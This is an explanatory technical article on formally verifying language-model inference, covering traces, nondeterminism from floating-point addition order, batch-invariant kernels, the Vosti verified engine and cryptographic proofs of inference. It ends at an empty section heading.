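# Can the computation of a language model be formally verified through exhaustive tracing?

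## What a complete trace contains and what it could prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely written requirement. People mostly associate it with conventional software, but running a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is also an ordinary computation. Language models look like poor candidates for verification because their behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters produced by training, not from rules that someone wrote. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) points out that networks still "follow a precise sequence of instructions", as programs do, and so are in principle open to formal verification. A language model computes layer by layer and word fragment by word fragment, and a computer can store the result of every step.

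Whether a complete trace could prove a claim about a model depends on the claim. The claim that a model computed one reply correctly is much weaker than the claim that it never behaves in a certain way, and proving either one would not show that the reply is true.

### From prompt to reply

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture component by component. One example is Qwen3-32B, an openly downloadable model with about 32 billion parameters, or weights. It has 64 layers and a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025).

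Software called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are units of text such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that the Qwen family's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the number 408 takes up three tokens. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table. This row, called the token's embedding, is a list of 5,120 numbers in Qwen3-32B.

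That list is the starting state of what researchers call the residual stream. Every token position has its own, and every layer changes it by adding something to it. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and a normalisation step rescales the numbers before each. If x is the stream at one position when it enters a layer, then

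x′ = x + Attention(x and the streams at all earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer.

Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention block consists of heads, 64 per layer in Qwen3-32B. Each head multiplies the stream at the current position by a weight matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the streams at the current and earlier positions by two other matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each position. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is the score for that key's position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, and a last matrix converts the average into an update to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. In its basic form, it multiplies the stream at that position by a matrix, applies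 a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final stream into logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then gives token i the probability exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where z stands for the logits. This completes one forward pass, a single run of the network over a sequence of tokens that yields a probability for each possible next token.

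Randomness enters only when the software draws a token from the probabilities. It can do this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, then generating a pseudo-random number in the interval and taking the token whose segment contains it. A sampling seed fixes the series of pseudo-random numbers, so sampling with a given seed is deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verified inference software, treats sampling as a deterministic function of the logits and the sampler's state. The software appends the drawn token to the sequence and runs the network again for the next one, until it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply. In practice, it stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, which should not change the result.

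### The record of one run

A trace is the complete record of the intermediate values in this process: every embedding, query, key, value, attention weight, MLP activation and residual stream state, all the logits and probabilities, and the random choices that selected each token. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens in Qwen3-32B, the residual stream states at the end of each layer contain about 1.3 billion numbers in total. There are about 34 billion attention weights, because each of the model's 4,096 attention heads (64 in each of 64 layers) has one weight for every pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position.

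A checker starts from the prompt and the weights and confirms that each entry in the trace follows from the entries before it. If the embeddings and every later step are correct, the last token is correct too. The checker needs to know exactly which arithmetic the server used, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded result.

None of this requires anyone to understand the numbers. In *InTraVisTo*, Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) present a tool that records the hidden state at every layer and position while a model writes, and displays each state as the vocabulary token it most resembles. They built it because the transformer remains a black box in the sense that it is hard to see how low-level manipulations of data add up to the reasoning in the output, even though every manipulation can be inspected. Interpretability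 researchers try to explain this connection by redescribing the numbers in terms of readable features, which is a separate task from recording them.

The gap already opens in networks small enough to trace by hand. Bollig gives two that have the same shape, with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation known as ReLU. The weights of one network are all 1, −1 or 0, and it computes

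ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The other network has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. Given the inputs 3 and 2, its hidden units take the values 1.39, 1.96 and 1.03, and its output is 3.049. This trace of the run is complete and correct, but it does not show what function the network computes. Bollig remarks that this is not clear from the weights either.

### Specifications, proofs and soundness

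Testing the network with the untidy weights on a few inputs can lead to a false generalisation. It outputs 9.026 for inputs 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Together with the earlier output of 3.049, these results suggest that the network returns roughly the larger of its two inputs. All three tests fit that rule, but when both inputs are −5, all three hidden units are zero and the output is 0.07 instead of roughly −5.

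With the tidy weights, a proof is possible. For any number x₂, ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂, so the output is x₂ plus the larger of x₁ − x₂ and zero, which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. This proof covers every pair of real numbers and doesn't require running the network on any of them.

The specification is the statement that such a proof establishes. For neural networks, it usually has the form "if the input lies in this set, then the output lies in that set", which *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) writes in symbols. A typical example is robustness, which requires that altering an image by less than a stated amount never changes the label a classifier gives it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verification programs commonly search for a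 counterexample, an input in the set whose output violates the requirement. The property holds if the search proves that none exists.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false statement. It may still fail to certify a true one, and many practical methods do. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate why with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels, z is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A method that saves computation by keeping only a range for each intermediate value finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Because it does not track that they depend on the same inputs, it concludes that z lies between −4 and 4. It can therefore certify that z stays below 5, but it returns "unknown" when the specification is that z stays below 3, although that is also true.

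Soundness protects against false certificates, but not against a specification that leaves out what people care about. Qin and colleagues' specification requires, roughly, that the same prompt and sampler state always produce bitwise identical logits, however busy the server is. They note that a system could satisfy it and still produce different logits from the ones the model should produce. For example, an engine would pass if a bug changed its logits in the same way every time.

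### Four claims about one multiplication

Suppose someone asks a language model "What is 17 × 24?" and it replies "408". At least four statements about this exchange might be worth proving.

A complete and correct trace proves the *single-run claim*, which is that this model, given this prompt and this seed, produced this reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, writes this claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, W the weights, x the prompt, r a seed that the server did not choose, and F the exact function that the server promises to compute. A customer has reason to want this proof because a company that hosts a model could quietly substitute a cheaper one.

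The *single-prompt claim* concerns all the replies that the model could have given to the same question. An example is the claim that this model, when asked "What is 17 × 24?", replies "408" with a probability of at least 95%. A trace of that reply is enough to check this claim, because it contains the full set of probabilities at every step, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the digits 4, 0 and 8 and the end marker had probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, the reply had a probability of about 0.951, and the claim holds. The trace doesn't contain what the model would have written in the other 4.9% of cases. To establish that the model never replies with an insult, for example, someone would have to follow the other branches too.

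An *all-inputs claim* is that the model has a property on every input in a stated set, or on a stated share of them. An example is the claim that, for any two whole numbers from 10 to 99 put into the same question, the model's most probable reply is their product. A trace of the run on 17 and 24 settles one case out of 8,100. One could run the other 8,099 too, but only because the specification fixes the wording of the question. Those runs would not cover a prompt that asks for "seventeen times twenty-four" or one that starts with a pasted email.

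The *truth claim* is that 17 × 24 is 408. This is true because 340 + 68 = 408, regardless of what the model outputs. If the model had replied "418", the single-run claim could still have been proved, but the proof would only have shown that the model really produced that wrong answer. Conversely, the single-run claim would be false if a dishonest server took the correct answer from a calculator and told the customer that the model had produced it.

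A specification for multiplication can require correct answers, as the all-inputs example does, because mathematics defines them exactly. Most of what people ask language models has no such definition. Bollig gives the example of a classifier for pictures of animals. It is presumably correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but proving that would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need a neural network. Robustness is a popular specification partly because it can be stated without such a definition.

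### Counting operations and counting inputs

"Exhaustive" tracing can mean recording every step of one run, or covering every input the model could receive. The second would take far more computation.

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights used to process the token, because each of those weights contributes one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) adds a term for attention, which grows with the length of the text. This term increases the count by a fraction of about n/12d, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the width of the residual stream. With 4,096 tokens and a width of 5,120, the increase is under 7%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also counts the operations for computing the logits, which add between 2% and 3% for Qwen3-32B. Without these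 two terms, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 2 × 32 billion × 4,096 operations, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁴, to process 4,096 tokens.

A person doing one operation per second would need about eight million years to finish the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a peak rate of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ low-precision operations per second for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. That is 10¹⁶ per chip, so a single chip running at its peak rate would finish in 0.026 seconds. Writing a reply takes much longer, because the software generates tokens one at a time and mostly waits for weights to arrive from memory, but the work is finite and servers do it routinely.

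Each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. A toy model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens and prompts of exactly four tokens has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and an ordinary computer can run the model on all of them. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, close to the size of Qwen3's, there are about 5.8 × 10⁵¹ prompts of exactly ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. Running a 32-billion-parameter model on all of these would take about 3.7 × 10⁶³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that there were 48,000 racks of the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, at the end of 2025. Running together at their peak rate, they would need around 3 × 10³³ years. Reusing computation across prompts that begin with the same tokens would reduce the work by a factor of ten at most.

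Faster chips will not make it feasible to check every input, because each additional token in the prompt multiplies the work by 150,000. Proving a claim about all inputs to a model of ordinary size therefore requires an argument that covers enormous numbers of inputs at once, as the two-sentence proof about the larger of two numbers did. It is much harder to tell whether anyone can find such arguments for networks with billions of irregular weights than whether a computer can store a trace.

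## Making one run exactly repeatable

Recomputing a trace confirms it only if the computation gives the same bits each time. On an ordinary inference server it often doesn't, even with the same prompt, weights and sampling seed.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. In a format with three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, needs five. Rounding like this makes the result of a longer sum depend on the order of the additions. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), give an example with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

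(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Writing out 0.1 + 10²⁰ exactly takes 22 digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so the computer rounds the sum to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals. A forward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications, and each entry in their results is a sum of thousands of terms.

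### How a busy server changes the order

The programs that carry out a language model's forward pass normally combine partial sums in a fixed order, regardless of which GPU core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Differences between runs are often blamed on cores finishing in a varying order, but for language models this explanation is mostly wrong.

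A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. The program that performs one operation on the GPU, called a kernel, divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and then adds their partial results. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) reproduces kernel code in which the batch size determines how many parts each row is split into. Customers can't see who else is using the server, so the same prompt gives them different results for no visible reason.

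Servers also process long prompts in chunks and keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache. Both practices can change how a kernel groups the numbers it adds. For example, an attention kernel that processes 128 positions in blocks of 32 needs four blocks when the cache is empty. If 80 positions are already cached and the kernel handles them separately from the new ones, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48, so it adds the same numbers in five groups instead of four.

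These differences usually affect only the last digits of the logits, which matters when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

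Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the replies diverge quickly. For *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then repeated them in batches of varying size. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched between the first difference and the second. These differences can distort benchmarks. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which changing the batch size, GPU count and GPU generation moved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

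### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for one request is the same whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way to achieve this is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size. This is harder to do for attention, because the kernel has to split the work to be fast when the cache is long. If it splits 1,000 cached positions evenly among four cores, each gets 250, but the best number of cores, and therefore the size of each part, depends on the load. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the parts instead, so that 1,000 positions always give three parts of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds with these kernels instead of 26.

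Two widely used inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, soon added deterministic modes based on this work; LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the SGLang mode. These modes can slow generation. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests and found that deterministic mode cut throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second, although only one of the requests needed determinism. Their own system generates tokens at full speed, then replays them in fixed-size windows, which keeps the order of the sums the same. If a replayed token differs, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there.

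Some of the slowdown probably comes from kernels that aren't yet well optimized. Yang and colleagues wrote kernels that reproduce the results of cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source matrix library, bit for bit. On large multiplications, these ran at 56–93% of cuBLAS's speed, while kernels that a standard compiler generated with no constraint on the order of operations ran at 61–88%.

### A definition for the whole engine

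Batch size is only one source of variation. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues published a definition of determinism for a complete inference engine and Vosti, a verified engine they built to satisfy it.

The definition fixes a configuration W, which includes the weights, the number formats and every feature of the hardware and software that can affect a value. For a request r in an execution T of the engine, view(r, T) is the sequence of pairs (ℓ, y) that the request receives, where ℓ is the exact bit pattern of the logits and y is the token. The engine is deterministic if, for any executions T₁ and T₂ under W and any requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

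view(r₁, T₁) is a prefix of view(r₂, T₂), or the other way round.

The condition uses prefixes because one execution may have stopped earlier than the other. It constrains only the outputs an engine produces, so the engine may batch, chunk and cache in any way that leaves those outputs unchanged, or never produce any.

Qin and colleagues then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two alternative attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and one written in the GPU language Triton. They compared complete logit vectors under four kinds of variation: different batches, different chunk sizes, a cached or an uncached prompt, and decode against prefill. Decode means producing a reply token by token, and prefill means processing existing text in one pass. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched on every comparison. SGLang with the Triton kernel matched on only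 3 of 384 comparisons between decode and prefill, and missed one of the 14 cache comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, every production mode showed mismatches in every category:

| Engine and attention kernel | Batches | Chunks | Decode against prefill | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
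| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The comparison between decode and prefill matters most for checking a trace. A checker who has the finished reply could process it in one prefill pass, which is much faster than generating it again, but in most of these modes the logits would then differ from the server's.

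Some of the mismatches have known causes. In some layers, Gemma's attention covers only a window of recent tokens. FA3 uses an upper bound on the sequence lengths in the whole batch to determine whether to apply the window, and that choice also changes how it divides its sums. Another customer's long prompt can therefore change the result. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode. Qin and colleagues do not call these differences bugs, because the modes may still work as their developers intended.

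### How the proof works

Vosti's proof has one part for the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache, and one for the GPU kernels.

The engine is written in Rust, and Qin and colleagues proved theorems about it with Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust code. For each GPU operation, the engine proof assumes only that the result for a request is some function of that request's input, without modeling the arithmetic. Forward(W, h) stands for the logits that these functions produce for a history h of prompt and reply tokens, starting from an empty cache. The main theorem is that if certain invariants hold before an engine step, they also hold after it, and every request that receives a token in that step has logits equal to Forward(W, h). Neither the batch nor the cache is an input to Forward, so neither can affect the logits. Two requests with the same prompt and sampler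 state therefore get the same first token, which gives them the same history for the second token, and so on.

The KV cache may contain keys and values from another customer's request. The central invariant is that every stored key and value the engine could still use must equal, bit for bit, what a fresh computation on the same preceding tokens would give. Since keys and values depend on all the tokens before them, Vosti reuses a page of the cache only if the whole text up to that point matches. It finds candidate pages by hash, a short fingerprint of the tokens, then compares the tokens themselves in case two texts have the same hash. It never overwrites a shared page, and it deletes a page only when no request is using it and no later page builds on it.

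A separate analyzer proves the assumptions about the kernels that the engine proof relies on. For matrix multiplication, it compares a run on a batch of any size with a run on just one token from that batch. Both runs start at zero and add products in ⌈n/b⌉ steps, where n is the number of terms in the sum and b is a fixed block length, so the number of steps doesn't depend on the batch size. The analyzer pairs the steps of the two runs and uses Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied), to confirm that paired steps read corresponding parts of the same inputs. The same operations on the same inputs in the same order give the same bits, so the proof doesn't require calculating rounding errors. In attention, one run may process extra blocks that belong to later tokens. The analyzer shows that the kernel masks these blocks for the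 token being compared and that they leave its running totals unchanged.

Neither part depends on particular weight values, so the conclusion covers every prompt and every schedule that the engine supports. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 65,000. Verus checks the proof in 53 seconds on a large machine. Qin and colleagues also ran 5,488 bitwise comparisons, 784 for each of seven Llama and Gemma models with up to 31 billion parameters, and Vosti matched on all of them.

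How much exact repeatability slows inference depends on the comparison. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but processes prompts more slowly than vLLM or SGLang. In a simulated series of long conversations, it finished sooner than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but later than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes.

### What the proof takes on trust

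The trusted base of a verified system is everything its proof assumes is correct without checking. Vosti's includes the GPU and the Triton compiler, which turns the kernels' source code into GPU instructions. It also includes the kernel analyzer, which at about 17,000 lines is longer than the engine. The analyzer's results are translated into assumptions that Verus accepts, but no tool verifies the translation, so an error there could make the combined proof wrong even if both proofs are valid on their own. The attention proof also assumes that certain numbers are finite, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs.

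Other tools could shrink this list. Yang and colleagues built checkers that read compiled GPU assembly code and decide whether two kernels always give the same bits. Across 51,152 compiled configurations on one Nvidia GPU, every pair certified as equivalent gave identical outputs on the test inputs. However, the checkers only cover the assembly code. Nvidia's software then translates that code into an undocumented machine format and may reorder additions.

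Vosti's guarantee covers only one GPU and one fixed configuration, so a different GPU model or compiler version could produce different bits. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, is one of these.

The most important limit, which Qin and colleagues stress, is that a deterministic program can still be incorrect and repeat the same error on every run. If two matrices contain only ones and each entry of their product is a sum of 8,648 terms, every entry should be 8,648. Yang and colleagues found that cuBLAS returns 8,640 on certain combinations of GPU and library version. It divides the sum among nine groups of threads, which add 960 terms each, and drops the last eight terms. PyTorch's usual multiplication function does not use the faulty routine, and Vosti uses its own kernels.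 But a run with this error would be exactly repeatable, and a checker that used the same library would approve its trace.

### Defining the right answer in Lean and Rocq

Catching an error like this requires a definition of the correct result that is independent of the software under test. Researchers have begun to write such definitions in Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), two languages in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

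*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) represents a network in Lean as a graph of operations, each with an exact mathematical meaning. The definition of attention, for example, includes the mask that hides later tokens. The same graph can use real numbers for a proof or a bit-level model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic for an exact run. One stage of training a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds in the bit-level model, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean can also run operations on a GPU, but its proofs don't cover the GPU kernels, whose agreement with the definitions is an explicit assumption.

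*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) defines what addition, multiplication and other operations must return in many number formats, and proves that its fast implementations return exactly that on every input, including infinities and other exceptional values. One of its examples shows why fixing the order of additions is not enough to make a run repeatable. The example computes ax + b in a 24-bit format, with a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The exact answer is −2⁻¹⁸. A processor instruction that multiplies and adds together rounds only once and returns this answer. Separate multiply and add instructions first round the product, 1 − 2⁻¹⁸, to 1, and then return 0.

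*ProofWright* (2025) translates programs written in PyTorch, a common Python library for neural networks, into formal definitions in Rocq and checks GPU kernels against them.

Vosti's proof shows that a reply's logits depend only on the configuration and the token history, but it doesn't specify what the kernels compute. TorchLean and FloatLib define what the kernels should compute. Connecting this work to Vosti's proof would require showing that each compiled kernel returns the defined result bit for bit, and Qin and colleagues leave full numerical correctness out of their scope.

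### What a trace needs before it can prove anything

A trace can prove the single-run claim only if every entry has exactly one correct value. For the formula y = F(W, x, r) in Solberg's paper, the server and checker must therefore agree on the function, the arithmetic and the seed before the run. The function comprises the weights, the architecture, the tokenizer and the rule for drawing tokens. The arithmetic includes the number formats, the order of additions in every sum and the points at which rounding happens.

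Arithmetic is the hardest of these to fix, because manufacturers and compilers change it to gain speed. If it isn't fixed, a checker can only test whether the differences between runs are small enough to be rounding noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Another option is to convert the model to integers, whose sums are the same in any order as long as they stay within range. Vosti keeps the original floating-point model and fixes its arithmetic for one configuration. A checker with the same weights, software and type of GPU can then rerun the model and require every bit to match.

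## Cryptographic proofs of every step in one run

Rerunning a model to check its reply requires the model's weights and a suitable GPU. Most customers of a hosted model have neither, and a company that keeps its weights secret can't share them for a check. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the server (the prover) computes the reply and then produces a file that lets anyone else (the verifier) confirm every step of the computation without repeating the steps or having the weights.

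### Committing to a trace

The prover first has to commit to the trace, so that it can't change the values later to suit the verifier's questions. It does this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same string. The prover hashes each value, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left, the root of a Merkle tree. A root over a billion values takes up 32 bytes, and changing any value would change it. To "open" one value, the prover sends it with about 30 other hashes, and the verifier uses them to recompute the root. The prover commits to the weights once, publishing that root in advance, and commits to a new trace for each request.

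A verifier who opened a few random entries of a plain list would almost certainly miss a single false one. Provers therefore commit to an encoded version of the list. In a Reed–Solomon code, the n numbers become the coefficients of a polynomial, and the prover commits to the polynomial's values at, for example, 2n points. The list (3, 5) becomes 3 + 5x, whose values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 8, 13 and 18. If the prover changes the 5 to a 6, three of the four values change, giving 3, 9, 15 and 21. Two different polynomials with n coefficients agree at fewer than n points, so any change to the list alters more than half of the 2n values. If the prover later makes a claim that doesn't fit the committed list, the verifier can detect the mismatch by opening a modest number of random values.

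### Turning steps into equations

The verifier checks equations, so every step in the trace has to become one. For a multiplication, the equation is ab − c = 0. Rounding takes a pair of inequalities. If c is supposed to be 1,003 divided by 16 and rounded to the nearest integer, the requirement is

0 ≤ 1,003 + 8 − 16c < 16.

Only c = 63 satisfies it, because the middle expression is then 3, while 62 gives 19 and 64 gives −13.

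No short equation describes an exponential or the other non-linear functions in a transformer. For these, prover and verifier agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair in the trace appears in the table. In the method that Sable uses, called LogUp, the prover first combines each pair into a single number using random multipliers. Suppose the trace contains the numbers 2, 3 and 3 and the table contains 1, 2, 3 and 4. The prover states how often it used each table entry, and the verifier tests whether

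1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) = 1/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 3)

at a random Z. The left side has one term for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry that the prover used, multiplied by its count. If the trace contained a 7, the left side would include 1/(Z − 7), which no set of counts could reproduce on the right.

All of this arithmetic is modulo a prime number p, so only remainders after division by p matter. This keeps the numbers small, but it could let a prover cheat. Modulo 97, for instance, 10 × 10 leaves a remainder of 3, so a prover could claim that the product is 3. A sound system has to bound every quantity tightly enough that no calculation can wrap around in this way.

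### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, lets a verifier check a sum of many terms by doing very little arithmetic. Suppose the prover claims that the dot product of the activations (1, 2, 3, 4) and the weights (2, 1, 3, 2) is 21. Label the four positions with the pairs (x, y) = (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The formulas

a(x, y) = 1 + x + 2y and w(x, y) = 2 − x + y

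give the listed activations and weights at these four points, and they also have values everywhere else. Let g(x, y) be their product. The claim is that g adds up to 21 over the four points.

1. The prover adds over y only and sends g₁(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 11 + x − 2x². The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 11 + 10 = 21.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes g₁(5) = −34. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −34.
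3. The prover sends g₂(y) = g(5, y) = 2y² − 18. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −18 − 16 = −34.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and computes g₂(7) = 80. The commitments to the two lists let it confirm that a(5, 7) = 20 and w(5, 7) = 4, whose product is indeed 80.

A prover who claimed 22 could send 11 + 2x − 2x² in step 1, since 11 + 11 = 22. This polynomial agrees with the true one only at x = 0. At x = 5 it gives −29 instead of −34, so the prover has another false claim to defend, which the verifier detects at the end using the values from the commitments. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the prover avoids detection only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points. Sable draws the verifier's numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴.

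Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The same protocol can check that billions of equations all hold. Each equation is rewritten as an expression that should equal zero. The verifier chooses random multipliers, and the prover shows that the weighted sum of these expressions is zero. If any expression isn't zero, the weighted sum almost certainly isn't either.

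Step 4 also lets the proof continue to earlier parts of the network. In a real model, the activations are the output of an earlier step, so the claim that a(5, 7) = 20 can start another sumcheck about that step. Sable's prover works backwards in this way from the reply to the embeddings of the prompt. The prover obtains each "random" number by hashing everything it has committed to so far, which stops it from knowing the number in advance. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later without exchanging messages with the prover.

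### An exact integer version of the model

Sable applies these tools to complete replies from openly downloadable models with about 30 billion parameters. It proves the computation of an integer function, F_O, which Solberg derives from the original model. Every step of F_O has exactly one correct result, whereas the result of floating-point inference depends on the order of additions. The residual stream consists of 24-bit integers. Before a matrix multiplication, F_O rounds them to integers from −127 to 127, the same range as the weights, and records the scale as a power of two. A sum of 32,768 such products stays below 2²⁹ and the prime is about 2³¹, so the sum can't wrap around.

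F_O includes the choice of each token. Every token in the vocabulary gets an integer weight of up to 4,096, which falls exponentially as the token's logit drops further below the highest logit. A hash of the seed and the token's position in the reply supplies a random number, which F_O scales to the total weight. If three tokens have weights of 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024 and the scaled number is 5,000, F_O selects the second, because its weight takes the running total past 5,000. F_O can never select a token that is less than about 1/8,192 as probable as the top one.

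The seed is a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the sampling settings and a random number from the customer. The proof also covers the rule for ending a reply. Otherwise, a server could cut a reply short and still prove every token it sent.

The prover already has the finished reply, so it processes prompt and reply together in one pass. In F_O, this gives the same logits as generating the reply token by token, whereas in many of the floating-point engines that Qin and colleagues tested, it would have given different ones.

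For 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the proof commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ values and performs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups. More than half of the values are attention weights, because the model has 2,560 attention heads and each produces about 134 million weights at that length. The trace doesn't fit in memory, so the prover goes through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recomputes what it can't store. With this many lookups, the test could also miss errors, because p copies of a forbidden term like 1/(Z − 7) add up to zero modulo p. The number of lookups is over 300 times p, so Sable divides them into chunks of at most 2³⁰, about half of p, and tests each chunk separately.

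On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, proving a 4,096-token sequence with Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds, and proving a 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds. Four separate 4,096-token sequences took only 253 seconds in total, because the work for attention grows with the square of sequence length. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with F_O. At public GPU prices, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

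The proofs for the three models Solberg tested are large, from 106 to 477 MiB, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. The verifier does not need a GPU or the model's weights.

Cryptographers call such a system sound even though a false proof could pass by luck. Sable's soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹ for each attempt. A prover who made 10²⁴ attempts would have at most about a one in ten million chance of success. The 2⁻¹⁰³ error is calculated as if the hash function were perfectly random, and 30 of the 103 bits come from a computational puzzle that the prover must solve before it learns which positions to open.

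The figure covers only the protocol, so a mistake in the verifier's code could still let false proofs through. Solberg tests the verifier by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and by trying targeted forgeries. In one forgery, the prover submits a wrapped value in a normalisation step. The verifier rejects this proof, but accepts it if a single bound is removed from the program. No one has checked Sable's protocol with a proof assistant, and Solberg lists doing so as future work.

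### The price of exactness

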